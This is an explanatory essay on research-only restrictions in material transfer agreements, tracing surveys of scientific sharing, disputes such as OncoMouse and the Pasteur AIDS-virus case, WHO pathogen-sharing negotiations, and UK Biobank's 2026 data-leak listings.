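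The last row gives averages, so a few researchers may account for many of the abandoned projects and delays. Eisenberg appears to have misread these averages as percentages of researchers. She writes that failing to get materials from academics led 22 per cent of respondents to abandon a project and delayed 68 per cent of them, but the survey found averages of 0.22 abandoned projects and 0.68 delays per person. Even so, problems with academic suppliers alone led to roughly one abandoned project a year for every nine researchers.

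The same academics told Walsh and colleagues that they had left only 6 per cent of other academics' requests unfilled, so the true rate probably lies between 6 and 18 per cent. But they left 31 per cent of companies' requests unfilled. This is the nearest the survey comes to measuring a research-only restriction in practice, although it does not record whether the academics refused because the requester was commercial.

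Paperwork explains less of the difficulty in obtaining materials than one might expect. Suppliers demanded a material transfer agreement (MTA) for 42 per cent of requests. Of those MTAs, 40 per cent were negotiated at all and 26 per cent took more than a month to negotiate, so long negotiations affected about 11 per cent of all requests. A university official helped negotiate only 16 per cent of MTAs. In most cases, the scientist seems to have decided alone whether to accept the terms.

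The terms were often demanding. Suppliers asked for reach-through rights in 38 per cent of MTAs, and 29 per cent of final agreements contained them. Companies asked for them in 63 per cent of their MTAs and academic suppliers in 29 per cent of theirs, even though NIH had advised universities against most such terms five years earlier. Thirty per cent of all MTAs restricted publication, and 70 per cent of those covering drugs did.

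Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, had found similar difficulties in a 2000 survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that 47 per cent of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data, materials or information about published work had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 per cent said that they had refused anyone. Part of this gap may arise because one laboratory can refuse dozens of colleagues who want the same mouse. That can't explain the gap between 6 and 18 per cent in the later survey, because both figures count requests, not people.

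Junior researchers had the same problem. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports that, in a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences, 23 per cent had asked for information, data, materials or programming and not received it.

Walsh and colleagues thought refusals to share were becoming more common, because Campbell's geneticists had reported that about 10 per cent of requests failed and their own genomics researchers reported 18 per cent. But when Campbell's group repeated its survey in 2013, the share of scientists who had refused a request, or had one refused, had not changed significantly. Scientists had, however, changed where they sent their requests. Over three years, the average scientist received 10.8 requests from other academics, down from 19.4 in the earlier survey. Scientists now also made an average of 8.4 requests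 to repositories, whose standard terms make it harder for individual scientists to refuse.

### The burden of inertia

The surveys found that scientists were obstructed less by patents than by the need to get materials from others. One would expect the opposite, because a patent binds even someone who invents the same thing independently, while anyone may copy an unpatented cell line if they can work out how. Eisenberg explains the finding by which side has to act before anything changes, which she calls the burden of inertia. A patent owner has to discover who is using the invention and pursue them, whereas a scientist who needs a cell line has to find the person who holds it and persuade them to send it.

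Suppose that negotiating a licence would cost either side $5,000 in staff time, and that the licence is worth $2,000 to an academic laboratory. If the laboratory is using a patented method, the owner would have to spend $5,000 to collect at most $2,000, so the owner does nothing and the experiment goes ahead. If the laboratory needs a mouse that only one other group has, it would have to spend $5,000 itself for something worth $2,000, so the experiment does not happen. High negotiating costs therefore protect the laboratory only when it can go ahead without the owner's cooperation.

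The holder of a material has this advantage only if the material is expensive for others to make and easy for the holder to withhold. Mice and antibodies often meet both conditions. Researchers in Walsh and colleagues' survey gave time and cost as the main reason for not making a material themselves, rating its importance at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Patents averaged 1.6, although they mattered considerably more for drugs.

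Eisenberg also points out that lawmakers and courts sometimes move the burden deliberately. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a drug company that sues a generic competitor can automatically hold up the competitor's FDA approval for 30 months while the case is pending, without first convincing a judge that it is likely to win. Courts also held commercial copy shops liable for photocopying course readings without permission. Many shops then refused to print a course pack until the professor had cleared the rights, so publishers no longer had to look for infringing professors.

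The survey supports Eisenberg's account of where research is held up, since a patent on a requested material made no significant difference to whether it arrived. The account explains refusals less well. Suppliers who asked for a material transfer agreement were more likely to send the material, probably because someone who means to refuse doesn't bother with a contract. We would expect the opposite if the burden of negotiating were the main reason for refusing. There is weaker evidence that particular terms, such as royalties and limits on publication, made a transfer less likely.

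Rivalry seems to matter more. Each additional competing laboratory lowered the odds of a request succeeding by about 6 per cent, and the odds for a drug were about a tenth of those for other materials. Scientists also refused more often if they had commercial interests or received many requests relative to their budgets. Their reluctance has such an effect because the person asking can't go ahead without their cooperation.

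Katherine Strandburg, another legal scholar, thinks owners refrain from enforcing their patents for more than financial reasons. Eisenberg summarises her as arguing that scientists in universities and industry share a norm of ignoring patents on research tools, and that they distinguish using a tool in research from profiting from it. Eisenberg accepts that norms and costs probably both play a part. The pursuit of genetic testing laboratories fits both explanations, because the laboratories were more profitable to pursue and closer to the kind of use that scientists who share the norm would condemn.

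The burden of inertia falls on the user only until the cells arrive. After that, a provider who wants to enforce a research-only restriction has to find out whether the recipient has given the cells to a company, much as a patent owner has to look for infringers.

### Sending materials without an agreement

Campbell's 2013 survey also asked life scientists at American universities and research centres how often they shared data or materials without an MTA when they knew that their institution required one. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) reports answers from 1,165 of them, 41 per cent of those eligible.

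| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Always | 5% |
| Sometimes | 19% |
| Rarely | 10% |
| Never | 57% |
| Did not know the institution's policy | 9% |

About a third of these scientists had therefore knowingly broken the rule at least occasionally, and the real figure may be higher, since people tend to under-report such conduct even in anonymous surveys. Most of those who broke the rule did so to save time and avoid red tape. Eighty-five per cent called the time an MTA takes a moderately or very important reason, and 82 per cent said the same of red tape. Forty-eight per cent cited a principled objection to the restrictions. Pham-Kanter and colleagues suggest a central clearing house for MTAs, because repositories had already reduced this kind of work for scientists.

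The survey did not cover what happened to the materials afterwards. Most may well have gone to academics who used them for research an MTA would have allowed. But a scientist who gets cells from a friend without paperwork may not know that an earlier laboratory received them under a ban on commercial use, and the original provider no longer has a record of who has them.

None of these surveys measured how often research materials reached commercial use. Walsh and colleagues counted unfilled requests and asked what people knew about patents, and Pham-Kanter and colleagues counted missing agreements. A laboratory could ignore every patent and never help a company, while another could sign every MTA and later use a provider's cells in a spin-out. Neither low awareness of patents nor the lack of complaints therefore establishes how common such commercial use was.

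### What DuPont's terms cost

Restrictions can also prevent research that the owner would have lost nothing by allowing. The best-known dispute concerned two kinds of genetically engineered mice. In 1984, Harvard scientists created the OncoMouse, which is genetically prone to cancer. DuPont had sponsored the work and received an exclusive licence to the patent. It also controlled rights to Cre-lox, a technique for deleting a chosen gene in chosen tissues of a mouse. Both the OncoMouse and Cre-lox mice became important research tools. The OncoMouse patent claimed any non-human mammal carrying an activated cancer gene introduced at the embryonic stage, so scientists were unlikely to find a way around it.

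The management scholar Fiona Murray reconstructed the dispute from interviews and documents, and Eisenberg summarises her account. DuPont charged $50 per mouse. Researchers could not breed or share the mice, had to report their results to DuPont every year, and had to give DuPont rights in any future discovery they made using the mice, which is known as a reach-through term. The ban on breeding was hard to reconcile with geneticists' routine practice of crossing strains to study two genes together.

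Some scientists responded with what Murray calls civil disobedience. They knowingly infringed the patent by making their own cancer-prone mice, and they urged their universities not to sign DuPont's agreement. The National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on access to engineered mice in 1993, and the director of NIH eventually joined the negotiations. After four years of talks, DuPont agreed to let academic scientists use OncoMice without charge for noncommercial purposes. NIH and DuPont reached a similar agreement on Cre-lox mice in the late 1990s.

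DuPont's OncoMouse agreement with NIH replaced broad claims with terms closer to an ordinary research-only restriction. Scientists still needed a DuPont material transfer agreement to send the mice to another institution, and they could not use them in company-sponsored research. The ban on company-sponsored research was stricter than the UBMTA, biologists' standard agreement, which allows some of it. Disputes continued for years. Some universities thought the NIH agreement should be enough on its own, while DuPont increasingly tried to enforce its patent.

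Surveys are a poor way to measure how much such terms hinder research because people may give up before they ask. In Walsh and colleagues' sample, 10 per cent of researchers said unreasonable terms for research inputs were an important reason they had not pursued a project they had considered, but only 3 per cent said the same of too many patents. Citation records suggest that patents have a larger effect than those answers indicate. Walsh and colleagues mention research by Scott Stern and Murray, and by Bhaven Sampat, which found that a paper received roughly 10 per cent fewer citations than expected after a patent issued on the same result. That figure would reflect the choices of scientists who moved to another topic because of a patent, even if they never asked for permission.

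In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray and four co-authors used the NIH agreements for a more direct test. They tracked how often later papers cited the papers that first described particular engineered mice. The agreements with DuPont covered only some of the mice, so citations to the others showed what would probably have happened anyway. After the agreements, citations to papers on the affected mice rose significantly relative to the others. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not cited the mice before, and from work on new subjects. The comparison covers technologies that one unusually assertive company controlled, and citations are only a rough measure of research. Still, the change suggests that DuPont's terms had done more than annoy laboratories already working with the mice.

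## What happened when research samples ended up in commercial products?

Lawsuits provide more information than surveys about where samples go after delivery, but providers seldom sue unless someone is making a lot of money from the result. The best-documented dispute is over the virus that causes AIDS. In 1983 the Institut Pasteur in Paris sent samples of the virus to the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, for research only. NCI scientists used it to invent a blood test, which the US government patented and licensed to companies. The government did not officially acknowledge until 1994 that its scientists had used the French virus.

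### The Institut Pasteur's receipt

Luc Montagnier's group at Pasteur isolated the virus early in 1983 and named it LAV. In April Robert Gallo, who ran a laboratory at NCI, wrote to ask for infected cells. He promised to send Montagnier his results and to give the cells to nobody else without permission. His laboratory received some virus in July and more in September, when Mikulas Popovic, a visiting scientist there, signed a receipt that Pasteur had written.

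Judge Merow of the US Claims Court, which hears claims against the federal government, reproduced the receipt in a 1986 opinion. Under its terms, only Popovic could use the virus, and only for biological, immunological and nucleic acid studies. He needed written consent from Pasteur's director to use it for any industrial purpose or to pass it to companies or other scientists. The receipt contained nothing about patents or about virus that the laboratory might grow from the samples.

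Pasteur had applied for a British patent on its blood test eight days before Popovic signed, and it applied for an American one in December. Gallo's group filed its American application later, in April 1984, but the government received its patent in May 1985, while Pasteur was still waiting. Five companies took licences and owed the government a 5 per cent royalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Suing U.S. in Fight for Royalties on AIDS Test*.

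In August 1985, Pasteur's director, Raymond Dedonder, told officials in Washington that the licensed companies could stay on the market if Pasteur received royalties. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, replied that it saw no basis for this. Pasteur sued the United States that December for breach of contract, asking for an account of the royalties and more than $1 million in damages.

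The government answered that NCI had found its virus independently, and that in any case Popovic, who held a fellowship and was not a regular employee, could not make a contract for the United States. NCI's deputy director said that no laboratory scientist had the authority to sign agreements about patent rights or royalties. Merow was inclined to agree, because a contract that controlled patent rights and exposed the government to large damages seemed to need an assistant secretary's approval. He left the question open only because Gallo's laboratory had sent cells to Denmark in 1984 with a form that prohibited commercial use. If NCI had an official policy of imposing such terms, its scientists might also have had the authority to accept them. The later UBMTA avoids this uncertainty by requiring the institution to sign.

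Merow dismissed the suit for a different reason. He classed the receipt as a government purchase, so the law required Pasteur to take its claim to a contracting officer first. The Federal Circuit reversed his decision. Judge Archer (1987), in *Institut Pasteur, Appellant, v. the United States, Appellee*, reasoned that Pasteur had supplied the samples free for joint research, so there was no buyer or seller. He added that scientists studying a deadly disease should not have to wait for procurement paperwork before exchanging perishable samples. The appeal judges gave no opinion on whether the receipt was a valid contract or whether anyone had broken it, and sent those questions back to the Claims Court. The parties settled before it ruled.

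### Who got the royalties

On 31 March 1987 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac of France announced that Pasteur and HHS would share the patent. Each would contribute 80 per cent of its royalties to an international AIDS research foundation, according to a transcript in the Reagan Library (1987).

According to *NIH Acknowledges Role Of Pasteur Virus In AIDS Test* (1994), in the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter, the two sides pooled the 80 per cent and each took back 37.5 per cent of the pool. The foundation kept the remaining 25 per cent for education and research in developing countries.

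By the end of 1993 the American side had generated $36.8 million in royalties and the French side $5.7 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS 'Investigative Memorandum' Revives Controversy Over AIDS Virus, Royalties* (1994). The pool therefore held $34 million. The last row of this table applies the formula the parties adopted in 1994 to the same royalties.

| $ million | United States | Institut Pasteur | Foundation |
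|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from own royalties (20%) | 7.36 | 1.14 | – |
| Share of the pool, 1987 formula | 12.75 | 12.75 | 8.50 |
| Total received | 20.11 | 13.89 | 8.50 |
| Total if the 1994 formula had applied | 15.86 | 18.14 | 8.50 |

Pasteur's director general, Maxime Schwartz, wrote in 1994 that the institute had accepted the original terms because American officials repeatedly told it there were two different viruses. In 1991 Gallo conceded in a letter to Nature that his virus was Pasteur's, and blamed accidental contamination in his laboratory. Tests that NIH had commissioned from Roche Laboratories confirmed the match. Gallo and Popovic had said their virus came from a mixture of samples from ten patients, but none of the ten samples contained the French virus. Gallo maintained that his laboratory also had at least one independent virus that would have worked for the test.

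Several investigations disagreed about whether Popovic or Gallo had done anything wrong. An HHS appeals board cleared Popovic of scientific misconduct in 1993, and the department then withdrew its charges against Gallo. Federal prosecutors twice declined to bring a case.

In a June 1994 memorandum, the HHS inspector general suggested that officials reconsider the royalties. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, had just told Schwartz that no change was warranted, but two weeks later he agreed to talks. On 11 July HHS acknowledged that NIH scientists had used Pasteur's virus "to invent the American HIV test kit". Pasteur's share of the pool rose to half and NIH's fell to a quarter. Manufacturers were paying about $6 million a year in royalties, so the change gave Pasteur about $600,000 more a year. Varmus said that the parties had reached the agreement without regard to culpability.

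It is hard to tell how much the receipt contributed to this outcome. Pasteur also had its own patent application, and the US patent office was already deciding which side had invented the test first. To enforce the receipt as a contract, Pasteur had to prove what had happened in someone else's laboratory, and most of the evidence was in NCI's notebooks and freezers. The inspector general concluded from Popovic's notes that Popovic had renamed cultures of the French virus "MOV", but Gallo's lawyer rejected that reading. The lawyer also argued that the virus's origin didn't matter to the patent, which covered a way of growing the virus and a way of making the test. A ban on "any industrial purpose" might well have covered a test made with the virus, but no court ruled on the question.

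### Cells and DNA that reached drug companies

Gallo had already testified in a dispute over KG-1, a line of human leukaemia cells. David Golde and Phillip Koeffler, of the University of California, Los Angeles, grew the line from the bone marrow of a patient who had agreed in 1977 to let scientists study his cells. They sent a sample to NCI with written instructions limiting its use.

A researcher at NCI noticed that the cells produced a little interferon, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. He sent a sample to the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, which the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche funded, and scientists there found a way to make the cells produce more. Genentech, a biotechnology company working under contract to Hoffmann-La Roche, then isolated the interferon gene from the cells. *Transcript of an Interview* (Golde and Wolfe, 1999) describes KG-1 as the source of at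 least one of the cloned interferons.

The university claimed ownership of the cells and royalties on the interferon. Hoffmann-La Roche also claimed to own the cells, and had applied for a patent on the interferon and the process for making it. The university's claim depended on owning the cells, because it had sent its instructions to NCI and had no agreement with the company. Gallo's handling of the cells became an issue in the lawsuit. He testified in 1981 that once his laboratory had published work on a cell line, it gave the line to any qualified scientist, whatever their affiliation. A laboratory that follows this custom can't also enforce a provider's limits on who may have the cells.

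Hoffmann-La Roche and the university settled in 1983. The company kept the right to use the cells and genes and paid the university an undisclosed sum. If the transfer had been between institutions that had signed the later Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), the university would have owned the interferon the cells made, as an unmodified derivative.

The University of California, San Diego, settled a similar dispute that year by granting a commercial licence. Hideaki Hagiwara had suggested that a researcher there use his mother's cells to make a cell line that produced antibodies to cancer. Hagiwara took some of the resulting cells to his father's institute in Japan without the researcher's permission. The university then agreed that the family could use them for research, but not transfer them to anyone else for commercial purposes. Within months the Hagiwaras claimed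 rights in the cell line on the grounds that the original tissue was theirs. The university kept the patent rights and gave them an exclusive licence for Asia.

The University of California's dispute with Genentech over human growth hormone involved no research-only promise. Peter Seeburg and other scientists at the university's San Francisco campus had isolated most of the DNA for the hormone, which doctors use to treat children who don't make enough of it. Seeburg then joined Genentech, which was trying to make the hormone in bacteria. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2019), republishing the student newspaper's 1999 account of the trial, reports that Genentech asked for the DNA and the university refused. On the night of New Year's Eve 1978, Seeburg went back to his old laboratory and took it. The university warned Genentech not to use the DNA without permission.

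Eighteen months later, Genentech agreed to pay the university $2 million for the DNA and other material, but the university reserved its patent rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stakes Are Huge in Genentech Patent Trial Over Growth Drug*. The university had applied for a patent in 1978 and received it in 1982. Genentech began selling the hormone in 1985. The university sued for patent infringement in 1990 and eventually sought $400 million in royalties and interest.

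At the trial in 1999, Judge Charles Legge ruled that it was irrelevant whether Seeburg had been entitled to take the vials. The jury had to decide whether Genentech's product infringed the patent and whether the patent was valid. Seeburg testified that Genentech had used the university's DNA in its product because its own team could not make the gene. Genentech admitted having the DNA but denied using the university's technology. Seeburg's testimony hurt Genentech's case, but he was an inventor on the university's patent and stood to receive a tenth of any damages.

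The trial did not resolve the dispute, and a new one was due to start in January 2000. Before it began, Genentech settled for $200 million, including $50 million for a research building, according to California Healthline's *GENENTECH*. The university thus received a hundred times as much for settling its patent claim as the $2 million it had received for the DNA. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the parties agreed on the $2 million before there was a product to sell. But the patent gave the university a claim that did not depend on how the DNA had left the university or on whether anyone had made a promise.

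### How rarely anyone sues

Bubela and colleagues searched American, British and European legal databases for variations of the phrase "material transfer agreement". They found 24 lawsuits and classified 23 of them. In four, one side accused the other of breaking the agreement, including its confidentiality terms. One involved a related claim of unjust enrichment, or unfairly profiting at another's expense.

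In the other 18, the agreement was only evidence in a larger dispute. It might help show, for example, who had invented something, who owned the material or which court could hear the case, even when nobody was trying to enforce its restrictions.

Laboratories sign a great many MTAs, so 24 lawsuits is a tiny number. Bubela and colleagues give two possible explanations. The more likely, in their view, is that universities lack the staff to monitor their agreements and have little reason to try, because most materials are worth so little. The other is that universities draft and monitor their agreements so well that recipients keep to them.

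Pham-Kanter and colleagues' survey supports them, since so many scientists would probably not have skipped required agreements if universities had been watching closely. In one of the lawsuits, a scientist at a medical campus of the State University of New York had set up a company to sell and ship the university's mice, charged the shipping to a university grant and failed to comply with university MTAs. The university tried to dismiss him, but a judge reduced the penalty to a suspension, partly because administrators had known what he was doing. The judge also found that he had not meant to profit personally and had expected the company to support his research.

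An agreement can't deter people who don't know its terms. US prosecutors charged a University of Pittsburgh researcher with mail fraud for ordering microbes from the repository ATCC for a colleague elsewhere, although the material transfer agreement prohibited passing them on. The court dismissed the charge, noting that prosecutors had not alleged that either man "even knew about the transfer restriction".

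The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often recipients break agreements. A search for "material transfer agreement" would probably have missed the Pasteur case, because Archer's opinion never uses the phrase and calls the receipt a "document". The disputes over KG-1 and the Hagiwara cells ended out of court, and the Genentech trial was about a patent. Once a sample has left, it is also up to the provider to act, and providers tend to learn about commercial use only when it becomes public. Pasteur could see a patent and test kits on the market, but a company that used restricted cells to reject a few drugs would leave nothing for a provider to find.

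Each explanation could be true of different samples. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug has good reason to check where its materials came from, even if no university is watching. An academic laboratory that borrows a common reagent has much less at stake. To find out how often companies and laboratories comply, someone would have to inspect recipients chosen at random.

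Restrictions can also fail because the parties didn't plan for the research to succeed. Bubela and colleagues describe a dispute between the University of Pennsylvania and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital over engineered receptors that direct immune cells to attack cancer. The parties didn't change their agreement's definition of a modified derivative when Pennsylvania moved from laboratory work to treating patients. Lawsuits followed, and the parties later settled.

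### Allowing commercial use for a return

A provider who expects commercial use can allow it from the start and ask for something in return. Governments adopted this approach for influenza viruses after a dispute with Indonesia. Countries had long sent free samples to a laboratory network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). These laboratories track how the viruses change and prepare strains that companies turn into vaccines. In guidance from 2005, the WHO had promised that the laboratories would not send viruses outside the network without the supplying country's permission.

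In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine without the country's permission. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, since scientists need them to notice when a virus becomes more dangerous. Both sides wanted companies to make vaccines, so a stricter ban on commercial use would not have satisfied either.

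WHO's member states agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It has one standard MTA for transfers between laboratories in the network and another for companies and other recipients outside it. To receive viruses with pandemic potential, a vaccine manufacturer must make at least two commitments from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, to reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, or to license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

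Companies that use the network also pay annual contributions, which are supposed to cover half of its running costs. The total was set at $28 million a year. Much of the money goes to laboratories and disease surveillance in developing countries. Collecting it is easier than collecting a royalty on a particular sample, because nobody has to trace a vaccine back to one virus and the companies need the network's help every year. The vaccine commitments are harder to judge because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed.

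The framework's MTA for companies applies when a manufacturer receives biological material. But the manufacturer can download a virus's genetic sequence, have the DNA made and design a vaccine without handling a sample. Moderna and BioNTech began designing their Covid-19 vaccines this way in January 2020, from a sequence that scientists had posted online. A condition attached only to samples would not have applied to them.

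Governments are now negotiating rules for pathogens beyond influenza. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system in which countries would share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences in exchange for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the main Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the details of this exchange to an annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex.

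Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the competing proposals they discussed in July. Both the African countries' proposal and the European Union's include WHO-coordinated laboratories, recognised sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, what terms to share them on, and when a company's obligations should begin. They also treat existing and new sequences differently.

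Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or set minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. Standard contracts would give countries more certainty, before they share a virus, about what they will receive. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had put forward drafts by December 2025. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 talks raised the subject.

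The scope was also still unsettled that month. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports for the advocacy group Third World Network that the draft left open for further discussion whether to exclude influenza viruses, which already have their own framework. The delegates who spoke to the group saw some convergence but no consensus. After another round of talks in November, member states reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly.

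In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, suggests that governments impose the obligations when they authorise or buy a product, so that nobody has to prove which sample or sequence a manufacturer used. He thinks the negotiators are wrong to attach them to access, because a country has little leverage over a company that can get the same pathogen from someone else. He adds that conditions on access could slow the scientific collaboration that a pandemic demands, and that tracking how companies use samples and sequences may be technically impractical.

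This would avoid the problem that delayed Pasteur's recognition for a decade. Regulators know which company is selling a vaccine, even if they can't tell where its scientists got the sequence. But the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those with the largest markets, and they often aren't the ones that supply the viruses. Countries such as Indonesia would have to rely on those governments to impose the obligations during a pandemic, when the governments' own citizens would be waiting for the same vaccines.

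## What changed when transfer agreements were applied to health data?

UK Biobank, a British charity, supplies health data under a contract that it calls a Material Transfer Agreement, even when it transfers only data. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 people, who answered questions about their health, gave biological samples and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. The agreement has to control files of their records, which can be copied at almost no cost and are much easier to pass on than cells.

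### What recipients agree to

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) is a contract with the researcher's institution, and its terms are not negotiable. The lead researcher signs only to confirm that they have read and understood it. Contracting with the institution avoids the doubt about the signer's authority that arose over the Institut Pasteur's receipt. If several institutions collaborate on a project, each signs its own agreement.

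Companies as well as universities may apply to use UK Biobank's data. Participants consented to "health-related research in the public interest" by both academic and industry researchers, according to a report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Any applicant, whether a drug company or a professor, needs an approved project. The agreement does not exclude commerce, but an institution may use the data only for the project that UK Biobank approved. It may not share, sell or give the data to anyone except its affiliates and contractors who process the data for it.

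UK Biobank claims no rights in what recipients invent, so its agreement has no reach-through term. A company can patent a drug or diagnostic test it develops from the data, but it may not patent the data linking genes to traits or use a patent to stop other approved researchers from working with the data it generated. Researchers who publish their findings must return the underlying results to UK Biobank, which can pass them to others.

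A project lasts three years unless UK Biobank extends it. When the project ends, the institution must destroy the data or make it permanently inaccessible, and confirm in writing that it has done so. It may keep its own results.

UK Biobank also has a right to inspect, which the standard agreement for biological samples lacks. Under the 2022 terms, it may audit an institution at most once a year, and only if it reasonably believes a security breach or other serious incident has occurred. Otherwise it relies on an annual report in which the lead researcher confirms the project is following the rules. If an institution seriously breaks the rules, UK Biobank can end the agreement, ban all the institution's researchers indefinitely and inform their funders. The agreement normally caps an institution's liability at the fees it paid for access, but the cap does not apply if the institution shares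 the data without permission.

### Bringing researchers to the data

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded its data and analysed it on their own computers. UK Biobank had replaced names, addresses and NHS numbers with code numbers. Once researchers had the files, UK Biobank relied on the contract to control how they were used, much as a provider of cells does.

Whole genome sequences were too large to distribute this way. In 2020 UK Biobank set up the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers could analyze data without downloading it, and opened it in 2021. Researchers could never download the genome sequences, but they could still download most other data. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data. Existing projects could keep their earlier downloads until their agreements ended. Some researchers received exemptions, including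 imaging specialists who objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

A service of this kind is often called a secure research environment. Its users still need to take out averages, charts and other results to publish. Each file goes through an output check before it leaves, to make sure it doesn't contain individual people's records. The NIHR BioResource, another British health resource, shares data in secure environments by default and applies strict controls before it releases anything from them.

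UK Biobank's platform had no output check. It marked UK Biobank's files as non-downloadable but let researchers download files they had made. A researcher who copied part of a table of participants into a new file and labelled it a result would have broken the rules, but the platform would not have stopped them.

UK Biobank already followed the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed for judging whether sensitive data is used safely. It covers the data, projects, people, settings and outputs. To check outputs, UK Biobank reviewed researchers' publications. This might catch a paper that revealed too much about somebody, but not a file that a researcher exported and never published.

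UK Biobank knew about this gap before anyone exploited it. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and NHS England not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it had an output check. It estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it planned to start procuring an automated system in early 2026. That system was not due until early 2027.

### The April 2026 listings

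On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could already download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

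| What the seller offered | Project the data came from | How the data left, according to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | One at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login and exported the data |
| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participants' data | The screenshot matched a project of Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital; a dataset linked to the listing matched one at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | No clear explanation |
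| A smaller set of records, with some health outcomes | One at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a researcher's login and exported the data |

UK Biobank believes someone altered the data on the platform and then exported it in all three cases. It traced the projects by comparing the sellers' samples and screenshots with its own records. It banned Second Xiangya, Tongji and the two hospitals whose project matched the screenshot, though it may reconsider the ban on the last two when it finishes investigating. Alibaba took the listings down and set up automatic searches for new ones.

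A second tip-off on 25 April concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers data analysis and training. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University and told the university to have the data removed.

The Committee believes that nobody bought data through the listings, but it had few ways to check. It relied heavily on what the hospitals said about their own staff, and it did not know who the sellers were working for, if anyone. UK Biobank had told a contractor to buy data from at least one listing as a test. The contractor obtained five datasets, one of which appeared to contain real participants' records, so at least one seller could probably supply what they advertised. An independent risk expert who advised the Committee pointed out that UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings and that UK Biobank might never have known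 about them without the tip-off.

The breach exposed a weakness in holding institutions responsible. The hospitals blamed two people who were not registered on the projects. UK Biobank could punish the hospitals by refusing them more data, which matters to institutions that want to keep doing research, but it could not punish a temporary employee in the same way. A ban also doesn't recover data that has already been copied. Britain's data protection regulator has separately asked UK Biobank for information to help it decide whether someone committed a criminal offence, and criminal liability would not depend on who had signed the contract.

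UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers. Some complained of missed thesis deadlines and interrupted projects, though they had done nothing wrong. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier news coverage of Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, and coverage of insurance companies using it had led to 31, so some participants evidently care who uses their data even when nobody has offered it for sale.

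### The copies that had already left

An output check can't recover files that people downloaded years earlier. The Oversight Committee reported that UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the platform became the default. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their agreements ended. Many may have deleted them but not replied, and UK Biobank could not tell which.

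Other data had reached public websites by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their analyses, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Guardian reported these exposures on 14 March 2026, a month before the listings came to light. UK Biobank said the researchers had acted unintentionally, but anyone who found the files could have copied them.

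The campaign group medConfidential took the exposures as evidence that UK Biobank had lost control of its dataset. The group argued in *Consolidated biobank questions* (2026) that UK Biobank was sending legal takedown requests to websites because it had no effective way to contact the researchers responsible.

UK Biobank now requires researchers to tell it about their public code accounts and to check new files with an audit tool before posting them. According to UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, automated tools search GitHub, Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models and datasets) and similar sites every day. If a researcher does not remove exposed data, UK Biobank can send the website a takedown notice under US copyright law, even though the website never signed UK Biobank's agreement. Takedown notices do not remove copies on private computers, where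 most of the old downloads would be.

UK Biobank says it knows of no one who has identified a participant from its data without that person's help in 14 years of sharing. Its Oversight Committee was less reassured, and found a lack of hard evidence about how likely such identification is. Someone who already knows a few unusual facts about a participant, such as a rare disease, might be able to pick out that person's record and read the rest of it.

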